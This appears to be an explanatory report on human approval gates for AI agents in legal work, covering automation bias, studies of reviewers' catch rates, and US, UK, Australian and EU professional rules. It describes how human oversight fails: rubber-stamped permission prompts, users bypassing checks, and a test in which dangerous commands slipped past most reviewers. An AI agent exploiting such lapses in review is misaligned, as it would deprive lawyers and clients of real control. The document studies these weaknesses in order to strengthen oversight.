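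### Why a lawyer might approve the wrong state

The same report offers two explanations for automation bias. People overlook signs of an error, or they think the system's judgment is better than their own. A lawyer reviewing the separation agreement may miss the California address, or she may notice it and assume that the agent has already taken it into account.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Thomson Reuters cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring, framing and other biases influenced their decisions, so legal training evidently doesn't remove anchoring. A lawyer who reads "Texas" first may look for reasons Texas could be right, and would immediately find one in the contract.

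Repeated prompts cause fatigue, and rare errors make it worse. Suppose the firm replaces its agent with a better one that gets the jurisdiction wrong in only 1 percent of matters. With 200 agreements a month, the lawyer now sees a wrong answer about once every ten working days, after clicking "approve" roughly a hundred times with no bad consequences. The Australian legal magazine LSJ reports that researchers at the University of Wollongong found a similar decline, which they call "verification drift", in which users start out cautious and gradually come to trust the polished answers.

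### Evidence from lawyers, law students and judges

A direct test would give lawyers both right and wrong proposals, then count how often they accept the right ones and catch the wrong ones. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) takes these two rates from research on automation in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. It finds that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely people are to catch the failures.

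One trial with law students comes fairly close to testing this kind of review. Four professors at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 upper-level students several tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, reports that each student had 20 minutes at the end to revise their own memo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weak memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Some students therefore seem to have accepted changes that made their memos worse.

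That result probably also applies to a lawyer who has to clear a draft in 20 minutes. It can't be used as a catch rate in the escaped-error formula, because it concerns the quality of whole memos rather than individual errors.

Other evidence comes from courts' review of default judgments. A claimant can win one when the defendant never responds, but someone at the court must still check that the claim meets the legal requirements. At one court, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found four debt cases with defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. It estimates that the court may enter many hundreds of erroneous default judgments a year in debt cases. Human review can evidently miss serious errors even when reviewers have no AI to rely on.

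*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that checks a case against the requirements and cites the documents behind each recommendation. The assistant cut errors by up to 62 percent and time by up to 34 percent compared with unassisted review. The largest gains came where reviewers would otherwise have had to search many documents. This supports giving the lawyer an evidence bundle with exact references. But comparing assisted and unassisted review doesn't isolate what happens when the recommendation is wrong, which matters most at a gate.

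Experiments on the general public may overstate lawyers' automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. Studies of experts doing work that matched their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. An employment lawyer deciding which law governs a non-compete is doing her own job, and she has a client and a reputation to protect. She may have less incentive to review carefully if she expects someone else to check everything later.

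### Approving a plan or supervising its execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two points where a person can intervene. The 248 online participants supervised an agent built on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than current ones, as it planned six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. One group could edit the plan, a second could approve or correct each action, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. The table shows the share of correct results.

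| Task | Agent's plan | Neither | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Holiday in Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| **Average** | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

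The differences between the averages aren't statistically significant, but some individual tasks are informative. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one. Only people who could edit the plan got the right result, and few of them did. In the holiday task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervising the agent's actions helped with that problem, but approving the plan couldn't.

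The participants also said whether they trusted each plan. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, trust works out at 79 to 97 percent for the flawed plans and 81 to 97 percent for the sound ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two kinds. This comparison is a little unfair to them, since the flawed credit card plan still led to the right result most of the time. But 80 to 89 percent also trusted the currency plan, which never worked without edits.

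The participants were running errands for a small bonus, and the flaw in the currency plan broke a formatting rule they had only just learned. A lawyer should know choice of law much better than they knew that rule. The holiday result is easier to apply to legal work, because an agent can still misread a statute after a lawyer approves its research plan.

Gates can also introduce errors. Plans that began with a perfect score of 5 averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after participants had the chance to edit them. The escaped-error formula doesn't count these added errors. If the lawyer wrongly changed 1 percent of the 94 correct jurisdictions in every 100 matters, she would add 0.94 errors, and the final reviewer would miss 0.56 of them. The gate would then prevent about 2.5 escaped errors instead of 3.1.

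No published experiment appears to compare approval gates directly with a single final review in legal work. The nearest evidence comes from two studies of everyday tasks, a timing experiment by Zhou and colleagues and a study by He and colleagues. Only the timing experiment included a single check at the end.

### When approval becomes a habit

Coding agents ask for permission much more often than a legal workflow would, so their makers can observe how people respond to many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the agent's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the whole plans it presents. About 62 percent of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands.

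Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so a 97 percent approval rate may be close to correct. To measure attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

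Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most prompts with that automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment and had none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. A lawyer who answers ten jurisdiction questions a day, each for a named client, would probably do considerably better, but these figures don't show how much better.

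They do make it harder to dismiss the main objection to gates, which is that a firm with many gates may end up with lawyers who approve work without reviewing it carefully, and a record that suggests they did. If the lawyer at the jurisdiction gate caught only 13.6 percent of the errors, the gate would prevent about half an escaped error per 100 matters. If the final reviewer were also laxer, as in the earlier example, 11.9 errors would escape in total, compared with 9.6 with no gate.

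Williams argues more broadly that, without evidence of how tools fail, institutions in the legal profession rely on policies, training and review steps that are easy to audit and create an "illusion of diligence". In his example, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification. A ledger of approvals could mislead in the same way, and perhaps more so, because each entry has a name and a time attached.

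### Ways to keep the reviewer alert

Fewer gates should reduce fatigue. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with an occasional large decision than with many small ones, although a user may also reject a plan because she has changed her mind. Reducing the number of prompts won't be enough by itself, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

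A gate can also **have the lawyer answer first**. The screen would show the address, the contract clause and the other facts, along with the question of which state's law governs the non-compete, and reveal the agent's proposal only after she has chosen. This keeps her from anchoring on the agent's answer, and if the two answers differ, she has a good reason to look again. One of the four lawyers interviewed for *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) does something similar when reviewing a colleague's report on a contract, searching the contract for key words to see whether the report has missed anything.

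The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses slow, deliberate thinking as a possible remedy for automation bias, but the legal studies above didn't test this kind of screen. The screen also wouldn't help if the agent had left the payroll record out of the bundle. A lawyer's unaided answer may be poor in a field she doesn't know. In the Minnesota trial, students who summarised unfamiliar law without AI did substantially worse than those who used it. Few firms would ask a lawyer to write her own separation agreement before seeing the agent's. Asking first is therefore best suited to short questions within the lawyer's own field, such as the governing law.

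**Requiring a reason** might slow the lawyer down, but the software should ask for one sentence whether she approves or corrects. If only corrections need a written explanation, approval becomes the easier choice, and the annotation experiment suggests that people will then correct less. The agent shouldn't draft the sentence, because the lawyer would then have one more thing to approve without reading. A reason like "He works in California, so the Texas clause probably fails" shows some thought, while "per contract" shows hardly any.

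**A different reviewer at the end** brings a fresh view but may miss the same errors as the first. The Anthropic test, in which one of the two reviewers was software, gives a rough indication of this overlap. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused six of those 116, but would have refused about 16 if human and software misses had been independent. The commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people too, and two lawyers with the same training probably have more in common than a lawyer and software. The second reviewer will be more useful if she starts from the personnel file rather than the first lawyer's conclusion.

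**Planted errors** are the only one of these measures that also shows whether the others work. The firm takes a closed matter, replaces the agent's correct answer with a wrong one, and puts the file in the lawyer's queue. The software must block the altered file from going out, and it should reveal the planted error as soon as the lawyer responds. Lawyers should know that the firm runs these tests, but not when.

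The planted mistakes have to resemble the ones the firm fears. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on students' use of AI writing advice, offers a useful pattern. Students received eight suggestions about their own proposals, four sound and four flawed, in mixed order. This mix helps distinguish students who reject bad advice from those who reject a lot of advice. For citation checks, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) builds a set of brief excerpts containing false citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) creates errors at three levels of difficulty, including some that cite the right case but point to a passage that doesn't support the claim. It doesn't claim that its errors match those in real AI drafts. For the jurisdiction gate, the firm would do better to write its own errors, starting with an employee who works in one state and has a contract that names another.

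Encountering errors may make people more careful. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. But people may overstate how much they check, and those who check more will also find more fabrications.

A small firm will need a long time to measure a lawyer's catch rate reliably. If she reviews one request at a gate for each of 200 agreements a month, and one in 50 requests contains a planted error, she sees four planted errors a month and takes five months to reach 20. If she catches 17 of the 20, her measured catch rate is 85 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 62 to 97 percent. The measured rate may also be too high, because planted errors make mistakes more common and so keep her more alert.

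Training is easier to organise, but attendance doesn't show that lawyers have become better at checking. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of training and access to an AI assistant. Judges who got the assistant with targeted training were more likely to adopt it. Greater adoption is a reasonable aim, but a firm that trains lawyers for its gates also wants them to reject more wrong answers.

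### What the approval rate hides

Suppose two lawyers each approve 98.3 percent of the agent's jurisdiction proposals.

| | Lawyer A | Lawyer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | 2% | 12.5% |
| Share of errors the lawyer catches | 85% | 13.6% |
| Approval rate | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Wrong answers approved per 100 matters | 0.3 | 10.8 |

If a lawyer never changes a correct answer, her approval rate is 1 − pg, where p is the agent's error rate and g is the share of its errors she catches. A firm can't work out p or g from the approval rate alone, because the rate depends only on their product. Lawyer A, who has a good agent and pays attention, has the same approval rate as Lawyer B, who has a poor agent and mostly doesn't pay attention, even though B approves 36 times as many wrong answers. Williams makes the same point, writing that high first-pass acceptance may reflect "a reliable tool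 or a lenient reviewer".

A low approval rate is just as hard to interpret. In one study that *Man and machine* reviews, judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and other studies report frequent overrides. Neither finding shows whether the judges overrode the right recommendations.

Better measures need some independent knowledge of the correct answer:

| Measure | What it shows | Weakness |
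|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | The lawyer's catch rate, g | Small numbers, and the test may raise her attention |
| Share of sound proposals wrongly changed | Errors that the gate adds | Lawyers may disagree about what is sound |
| Blind second opinion on a random sample | Both the agent's error rate and the lawyer's misses | Takes a second lawyer's time |
| Errors found later that had passed the gate | Real misses in real matters | Leaves out errors that nobody ever finds |
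| Time spent and sources opened | Whether she could have read the evidence | She may open a document without reading it |

A firm should use the first two measures together, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects all the correct work. In a test of citation-checking software that Williams describes, the detector that found the most errors (83 percent) flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. A lawyer who did the same at the jurisdiction gate would delay many agreements that had no errors.

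IMDA recommends monitoring response times along with override rates. Response times are easy to collect and are best at showing when a review was too fast to be careful, such as when a lawyer approves two pages of evidence after four seconds. But a long response time may only mean that the lawyer left the screen open while doing something else.

A firm can't conclude much from one approval. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that showing a psychological bias usually takes several data points. If a lawyer approves one error, she may have misjudged a hard question. If she approves nine of ten planted errors of the same kind within seconds, the firm has good evidence that the gate isn't working, and it should examine the review screen and her workload before blaming her.

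### Waiting time and junior lawyers

A gate delays work while a request waits for a lawyer as well as while she reviews it. If a request waits three hours on average and the review takes six minutes, the jurisdiction gate delays each agreement by just over three hours. A trigger that stops 14 matters in 100 lets the other 86 proceed without that delay. The lawyer could also answer all the day's requests in two sittings. This would interrupt her less, but some agreements would wait longer, and a long sitting brings back the problem of repeated prompts.

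Data from coding teams give a rough idea of how much approval prompts slow work. Anthropic reports that business users who replaced the prompts with its automated check completed about 25 percent more code changes. Those users may already have differed from the others, and developers face far more prompts than lawyers would. Verifying AI output also takes time, sometimes more than the AI saved, according to LSJ. A firm that counts only the drafting hours saved will therefore tend to give its reviewers too little time to check the work well.

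The effect on junior lawyers is less clear. IMDA warns that people who work with agents may lose their tradecraft, and an associate who only approves the jurisdiction an agent proposes may never learn to work it out. The Minnesota trial found no such harm in the short run. Students who had used AI to summarise the law did better than the others when they later applied the same law without AI in a 60-minute task. However, they could consult their earlier summaries, so they may just have had better notes.

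The trial didn't follow anyone for months or years, and the paper cautions that skills may decline with longer use. A junior lawyer who has worked out the answer for twenty jurisdictions herself is better able to question the agent's answer for the twenty-first. If she has to give her own answer at the gate before seeing the agent's, she gets some of that practice in her ordinary work, provided a senior lawyer occasionally discusses with her the cases where the answers differ.

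## What professional rules require of the reviewing lawyer

The binding American rules discussed below require competent work, reasonable supervision and a lawyer who answers for the result. None of them requires a lawyer to approve an agent's work at an intermediate step. Guidance from California's bar comes closer to requiring earlier approval, but it isn't binding and doesn't specify when the lawyer must decide. A firm could still break the binding rules by relying on a single final review that it knows isn't working.

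### The Model Rules and software

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, but they aren't binding until a state adopts its own version. The Texas lawyer handling the separation agreement is bound mainly by the Texas rules, while a California colleague advising her on the non-compete is bound by California's.

Rule 1.1 requires competent representation, defined as the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the matter. A lawyer who sends a Texas non-compete to an employee in California without checking which law applies may well fall short of that standard, and it is no defence that the software chose Texas law.

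Under Rules 1.2 and 1.4, the client decides the goals of the representation, including whether to settle, and the lawyer must explain enough for the client to make informed decisions. These rules affect the middle of the workflow more than the supervision rules do. The lawyer should tell the company that signing a void non-compete could be a civil violation in California before the agreement goes out, and preferably before the agent drafts it. But the lawyer can do that by telephone, and Rule 1.4 does not require the software to wait.

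Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers the supervision of nonlawyers. Under both, a firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance of proper conduct, and direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people they supervise act properly. A partner or supervisor is also responsible for someone else's misconduct if she learns of it in time to avoid or reduce the harm but doesn't take reasonable action.

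Rule 5.3 applies somewhat awkwardly to software because its text refers to a "person". Meyers and Adler explain that in 2012 the ABA changed the title from nonlawyer "Assistants" to nonlawyer "Assistance" and added comments covering services that rely on technology. California's rule still has "Assistants" in its title. The State Bar of California avoids the difficulty in a footnote to its guidance by basing the duty to supervise "technological agents" on competence. On that reading, a lawyer has to supervise an agent even if it isn't an assistant.

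### How much review Formal Opinion 512 asks for

The ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding (JD Supra, *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*), and state bars and courts may take a different view.

The committee wrote that how much a lawyer should independently verify AI output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less if the tool was built for legal work, or if she uses it for a narrow job such as generating ideas, particularly when her own experience gives her reason to trust it. In one of the committee's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

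However, lawyers may not rely on AI alone to give legal advice, negotiate a client's claims or do other work that needs a lawyer's personal judgment. The lawyer remains fully responsible for the work, whatever level of review she chooses.

For a firm that prepares 200 separation agreements a month, the contract example supports testing the agent's fact extraction on a sample. It gives much less support for letting the agent decide which law governs without review, however good its record, because that decision requires legal judgment. But the committee was writing about tools that generate content on request, and didn't say when in a chain of steps the lawyer has to apply her judgment.

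Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do. Some commentators read more into it. Filevine's article in the National Law Review attributes to the opinion the claim that a lawyer who can't explain how a tool reached its output can't meaningfully supervise it, but the opinion doesn't contain that claim. A duty to explain the output would give firms a strong reason to buy software that records its reasoning, as Filevine recommends.

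### California's guidance, proposals and statute

California has gone further than the ABA, in three texts of different legal weight.

In August 2025, the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider adding guidance on AI, including agents, to the comments on its conduct rules. In response, the bar's ethics committee also rewrote its own Practical Guidance. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), which presented the new version to the bar's trustees in May, describes the section on agents as the most substantive addition.

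According to the State Bar of California, lawyers must not deploy an agent in a way that lets it make "substantive legal determinations" without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer. Choosing Texas law is surely such a determination. Lawyers are also responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". The word "decisions" matters because a lawyer who reads only the finished agreement may never learn that the agent made a decision about jurisdiction. Still, she could comply at a final review if the draft came with a list of the agent's decisions and she considered each one.

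The guidance is stricter about actions outside the firm. An agent must not file documents or communicate with a court by itself, and it must not send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review. The rule on client information could apply well before the signature step. If the agent puts the employee's name and address into a query to an outside legal database at step 3, it has arguably sent out client information. A firm can set up the agent to keep names out of its searches instead of approving each query.

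The second text is a set of proposed comments to the conduct rules, which the State Bar has redrafted at least once. In March 2026, the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would have had lawyers independently review and verify "any output" of the technology. Read literally, that includes the single line in which the agent records that Texas law governs. In June, after public comments, the State Bar replaced this with a duty to exercise professional judgment about all aspects of the technology's use, including inputs and outputs. The June wording covers more than outputs but no longer has lawyers verify every output. Neither version requires the software to pause for the lawyer's review.

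The proposals are not in force. In early December, the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page listed AI amendments as open for comment until 12 January 2027. Any change would then need the California Supreme Court's approval. Mohebbi and Brewer stress that the proposals would change only the comments to the rules, not the text of the rules.

The third text, Senate Bill 574, is a statute that binds California attorneys from 1 January 2027. Under the bill, which GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces, an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. An attorney who uses AI must take reasonable steps to verify its outputs and correct any errors in the material she uses. She must also tell the court about the use of AI in any document submitted to it.

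The statute doesn't define "delegate", so it is unclear whether a lawyer has delegated the practice of law if she approves a finished agreement without noticing that the agent chose its governing law. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) argues that the law makes real decisions by attorneys "at substantive points" more important than nominal supervision. This prediction is reasonable and a good argument for a jurisdiction gate, but the statute doesn't specify those points.

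A separate provision bars court papers from containing any citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading" hasn't personally verified. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) notes that this applies even when AI had nothing to do with the citation. In Mondaq's reading, the responsible attorney can't rely solely on somebody else's check. So if an associate approves the authorities at an early gate and a partner submits the brief, the firm should ensure that at least one lawyer responsible for the filing has looked up every citation. The provision doesn't specify when she must do this, so she could do it before the draft exists or on the last day, provided it happens before filing.

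The statute's privacy rules also affect the separation agreement. An attorney may not enter confidential or personal identifying information into an AI system unless access is restricted to her and to people she has authorised who must keep the information confidential. This information includes dates of birth, financial information and the addresses of parties. A jurisdiction gate needs several of these facts, so a California firm would have to run it on a restricted system.

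### Other states and the courts

One New York State Bar Association guideline covers automated systems along with nonlawyers and vendors, and another addresses agentic AI specifically, so the committee evidently didn't think the first was sufficient. These guidelines are advisory, but New York's court rule, Part 161, is binding and has been in force since 1 June 2026. Under the rule, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that it contains no fabricated authorities.

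In Opinion 705 of February 2025, the Texas ethics committee took the ABA's general approach. It applied the existing rules to generative AI and expects lawyers to verify the output.

Courts have also relied on duties that apply however a lawyer prepares a document. WilmerHale describes *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), in which lawyers filed briefs citing nonexistent cases in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, then denied using AI and blamed typing errors. The court sanctioned them for breaking procedural and ethical duties and said that using AI was not the offence. It also warned lawyers to read everything they cite. Like the certifications under Rules 11 and 26(g), these duties apply to what a lawyer presents to a court or an opponent.

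| Text | Status | What it asks of the lawyer | Approval at an intermediate step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State versions of Rules 1.1, 5.1 and 5.3 | Binding | Competence and reasonable supervision | Not specified |
| Formal Opinion 512 | Persuasive | Review that suits the tool and the task | Not specified |
| California's Practical Guidance | Guidance | Review and approval of outputs and decisions | Yes for decisions, but at no set time |
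| California's proposed comments (June) | Proposal | Professional judgment about every aspect of AI use | Not specified |
| SB 574 | Binding from January 2027 | No delegation, verified outputs, personally verified court citations | Not specified |
| New York's Part 161 | Binding | Certification that authorities are not fabricated | No |

### Whether a sound final check is enough

Meyers and Adler doubt that the existing framework fits agents. They argue that the profession built it around people and limited-function tools, and that an agent is neither. Unlike an associate, an agent has no judgment that a firm can train and no licence to lose, yet it chooses its own next steps. Meyers and Adler would therefore have lawyers supervise the whole system of delegated decisions instead of the answer it produces.

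ACEDS's *Agentic AI Liability*, an article from an association of electronic discovery specialists, gives a practical reason for the same concern. An agent that misapplies a filter during discovery could leave out relevant documents in several matters before anyone notices. A lawyer who checks only the documents it kept would not see the error. The article recommends checkpoints at key decision stages but holds that the duties are the same for every technology.

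Artzt and deVadoss want the law to require human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions that affect jobs or other essential interests. This would help the employee in the example. The conduct rules protect him only indirectly, because the lawyer owes the duty of competence to the firm's client, the company that is dismissing him. But their proposal is for organisations in general, and it leaves open where to put the thresholds.

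The opposing view is that lawyers' existing duties are sufficient if lawyers take them seriously. Indisputably's *California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* argues that the proposed comments create no new duties and only spell out what conduct rules in most states already imply. Mohebbi and Brewer see the comments as reminders of existing obligations, but accept that further rules may be needed if AI raises problems the current ones don't address. None of them claims that a single review at the end is always adequate. Their argument supports final review because a general duty lets the lawyer choose how to meet it, and a rule written around today's workflows could soon be outdated.

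The separation agreement partly supports both sides. Suppose the lawyer receives the finished Texas draft, asks which law governs, sees the California address and sends the work back to step 2. She has acted competently and supervised the agent, and the employee never receives the bad clause. It would be odd to discipline her because the agent wasted three steps. A rule that required a jurisdiction gate in every matter would also interrupt her on the many agreements where the governing law is clear.

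Suppose that she approves the Texas draft after checking only its citations. Most of the new court rules and the discipline cases emphasise checking citations, but that doesn't test the choice of law. Rule 1.1 covers her mistake, but the practical advice has a gap. It concentrates on fabricated citations, which could leave a conscientious lawyer thinking that she has finished. Meyers and Adler's phrase is useful because it directs her attention to what the agent decided.

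A firm's managers may have to do more than an individual reviewer. On the earlier illustrative figures, about seven of the firm's 200 agreements a month would go out under the wrong law with final review alone. A partner who had measured this and changed nothing would find it hard to argue that she had made reasonable efforts under Rules 5.1 and 5.3. The rules can therefore require a firm to correct a known weakness, but the correction need not be a gate. A better agent, an automated comparison of the two states or a page of decisions at the front of the draft could also fix the problem.

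### England and Wales, Australia and the EU

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's codes make solicitors who supervise others accountable for the work done through them. Firms must have an effective system for supervising clients' matters and keep records that demonstrate compliance. The codes don't specify how many reviews a matter needs. The regulator accepted client approval of every step as one of Garfield AI's safeguards, but its codes don't require other firms to do the same.

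In *Ayinde v. Haringey* (June 2025), after lawyers had put false authorities before it, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their professional work, for example to advise a client or in court. The court also expected the leaders of the profession to take practical measures. Letting an agent draft from unchecked research probably doesn't breach this duty, as long as a lawyer checks the research before anybody relies on it.

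Australian regulators have been more willing to tell lawyers which tasks not to give to AI. In a joint statement of December 2024, the regulators in New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia advised lawyers to limit AI to lower-risk tasks that are easy to verify. Their examples of higher-risk work included analysing an unfamiliar legal concept. On this advice, a lawyer who doesn't know choice of law shouldn't give the jurisdiction step to the agent at all. The statement explains existing duties and isn't a statute.

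The New South Wales Supreme Court's practice note on generative AI, in force since February 2025, binds lawyers who appear there. It bars them from using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, and from relying on AI alone to verify citations in written submissions. The court thus prohibits AI drafting of this evidence, an early step that an approval gate would allow before stopping for approval. In August 2025, Victoria's regulator barred a solicitor who had given a court false AI-generated citations from practising as a principal and required two years of supervised practice.

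Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It doesn't apply to most law firms' tools, because ordinary research and drafting aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does cover AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. An arbitrator's research tool might therefore qualify, though an advocate's normally wouldn't. AI that decides whom an employer should dismiss can also be high-risk, as an employment use, but an agent that drafts the agreement after people have decided probably isn't.

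For the systems on that list, the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 14 mostly requires that oversight be possible. It requires something close to an approval gate only for remote biometric identification, where generally nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators have not written a similar rule for legal drafting.

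### What a gate record can prove

A record of an approval can help either the firm or its client, depending on what it shows. To win a malpractice claim, the client would have to prove that the lawyer fell below the ordinary standard of care and that this caused its loss. Under the preamble to the Model Rules, breaking a conduct rule doesn't by itself give the client a claim, but it may be evidence that the lawyer was careless.

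A good record is most valuable where the law is unsettled. Courts in many states don't hold a lawyer liable for a reasonable, informed judgment that later turns out to be wrong. Whether a Texas court would enforce the non-compete is open to argument, and the lawyer's defence would depend on showing that she had considered the point. A dated entry with the address, the leading cases and her one-sentence reason would be much better evidence of that than her memory three years later.

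The same software could record that she had the California address on her screen and approved Texas after four seconds. The company's lawyers would need little other evidence of carelessness. According to Mondaq's article on governing AI that acts, it is not accountability when people click "approve" without the time, context or expertise to judge what they are approving.

A firm isn't necessarily safer without records, since the address would still be in the personnel file and the lawyer would still have approved a defective agreement. The record mainly removes doubt about who saw what. That can be hard on an individual, because a general failure of the firm's review gets traced to one associate's approval. A partner who opens the record before dispatch, sees the mistake and does nothing also loses the defence that she didn't know in time.

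The National Law Review article advises firms to save the agent's reasoning log in the client's permanent file for high-stakes tasks. The log may help explain an error, but it is the agent's account and doesn't prove that a lawyer read it. Firms also can't assume that everything from the approval gate will stay confidential in litigation with outsiders. According to WilmerHale, SB 574 leaves open how far attorney-client privilege and the protection for lawyers' working papers extend to AI-generated material.

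A lawyer's approval also doesn't settle who is liable when the agent goes beyond it. The general counsel in the Legal 500 discussion said that authorization and liability for agents' conduct are contested, and noted that the Ninth Circuit vacated the preliminary injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in August 2026. So the lower court's order on when a shopping agent may enter a website is no longer in effect.

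Test results may be the most awkward records for a firm to keep. If a test with planted errors shows that a lawyer catches 14 percent of wrong jurisdictions, the firm has written evidence that its approval gate doesn't work, and a client who sues may ask for it. If the firm responds by retraining the lawyer or changing the review screen, it can use the same results to show reasonable supervision, so it should record what it did about each poor result and when.
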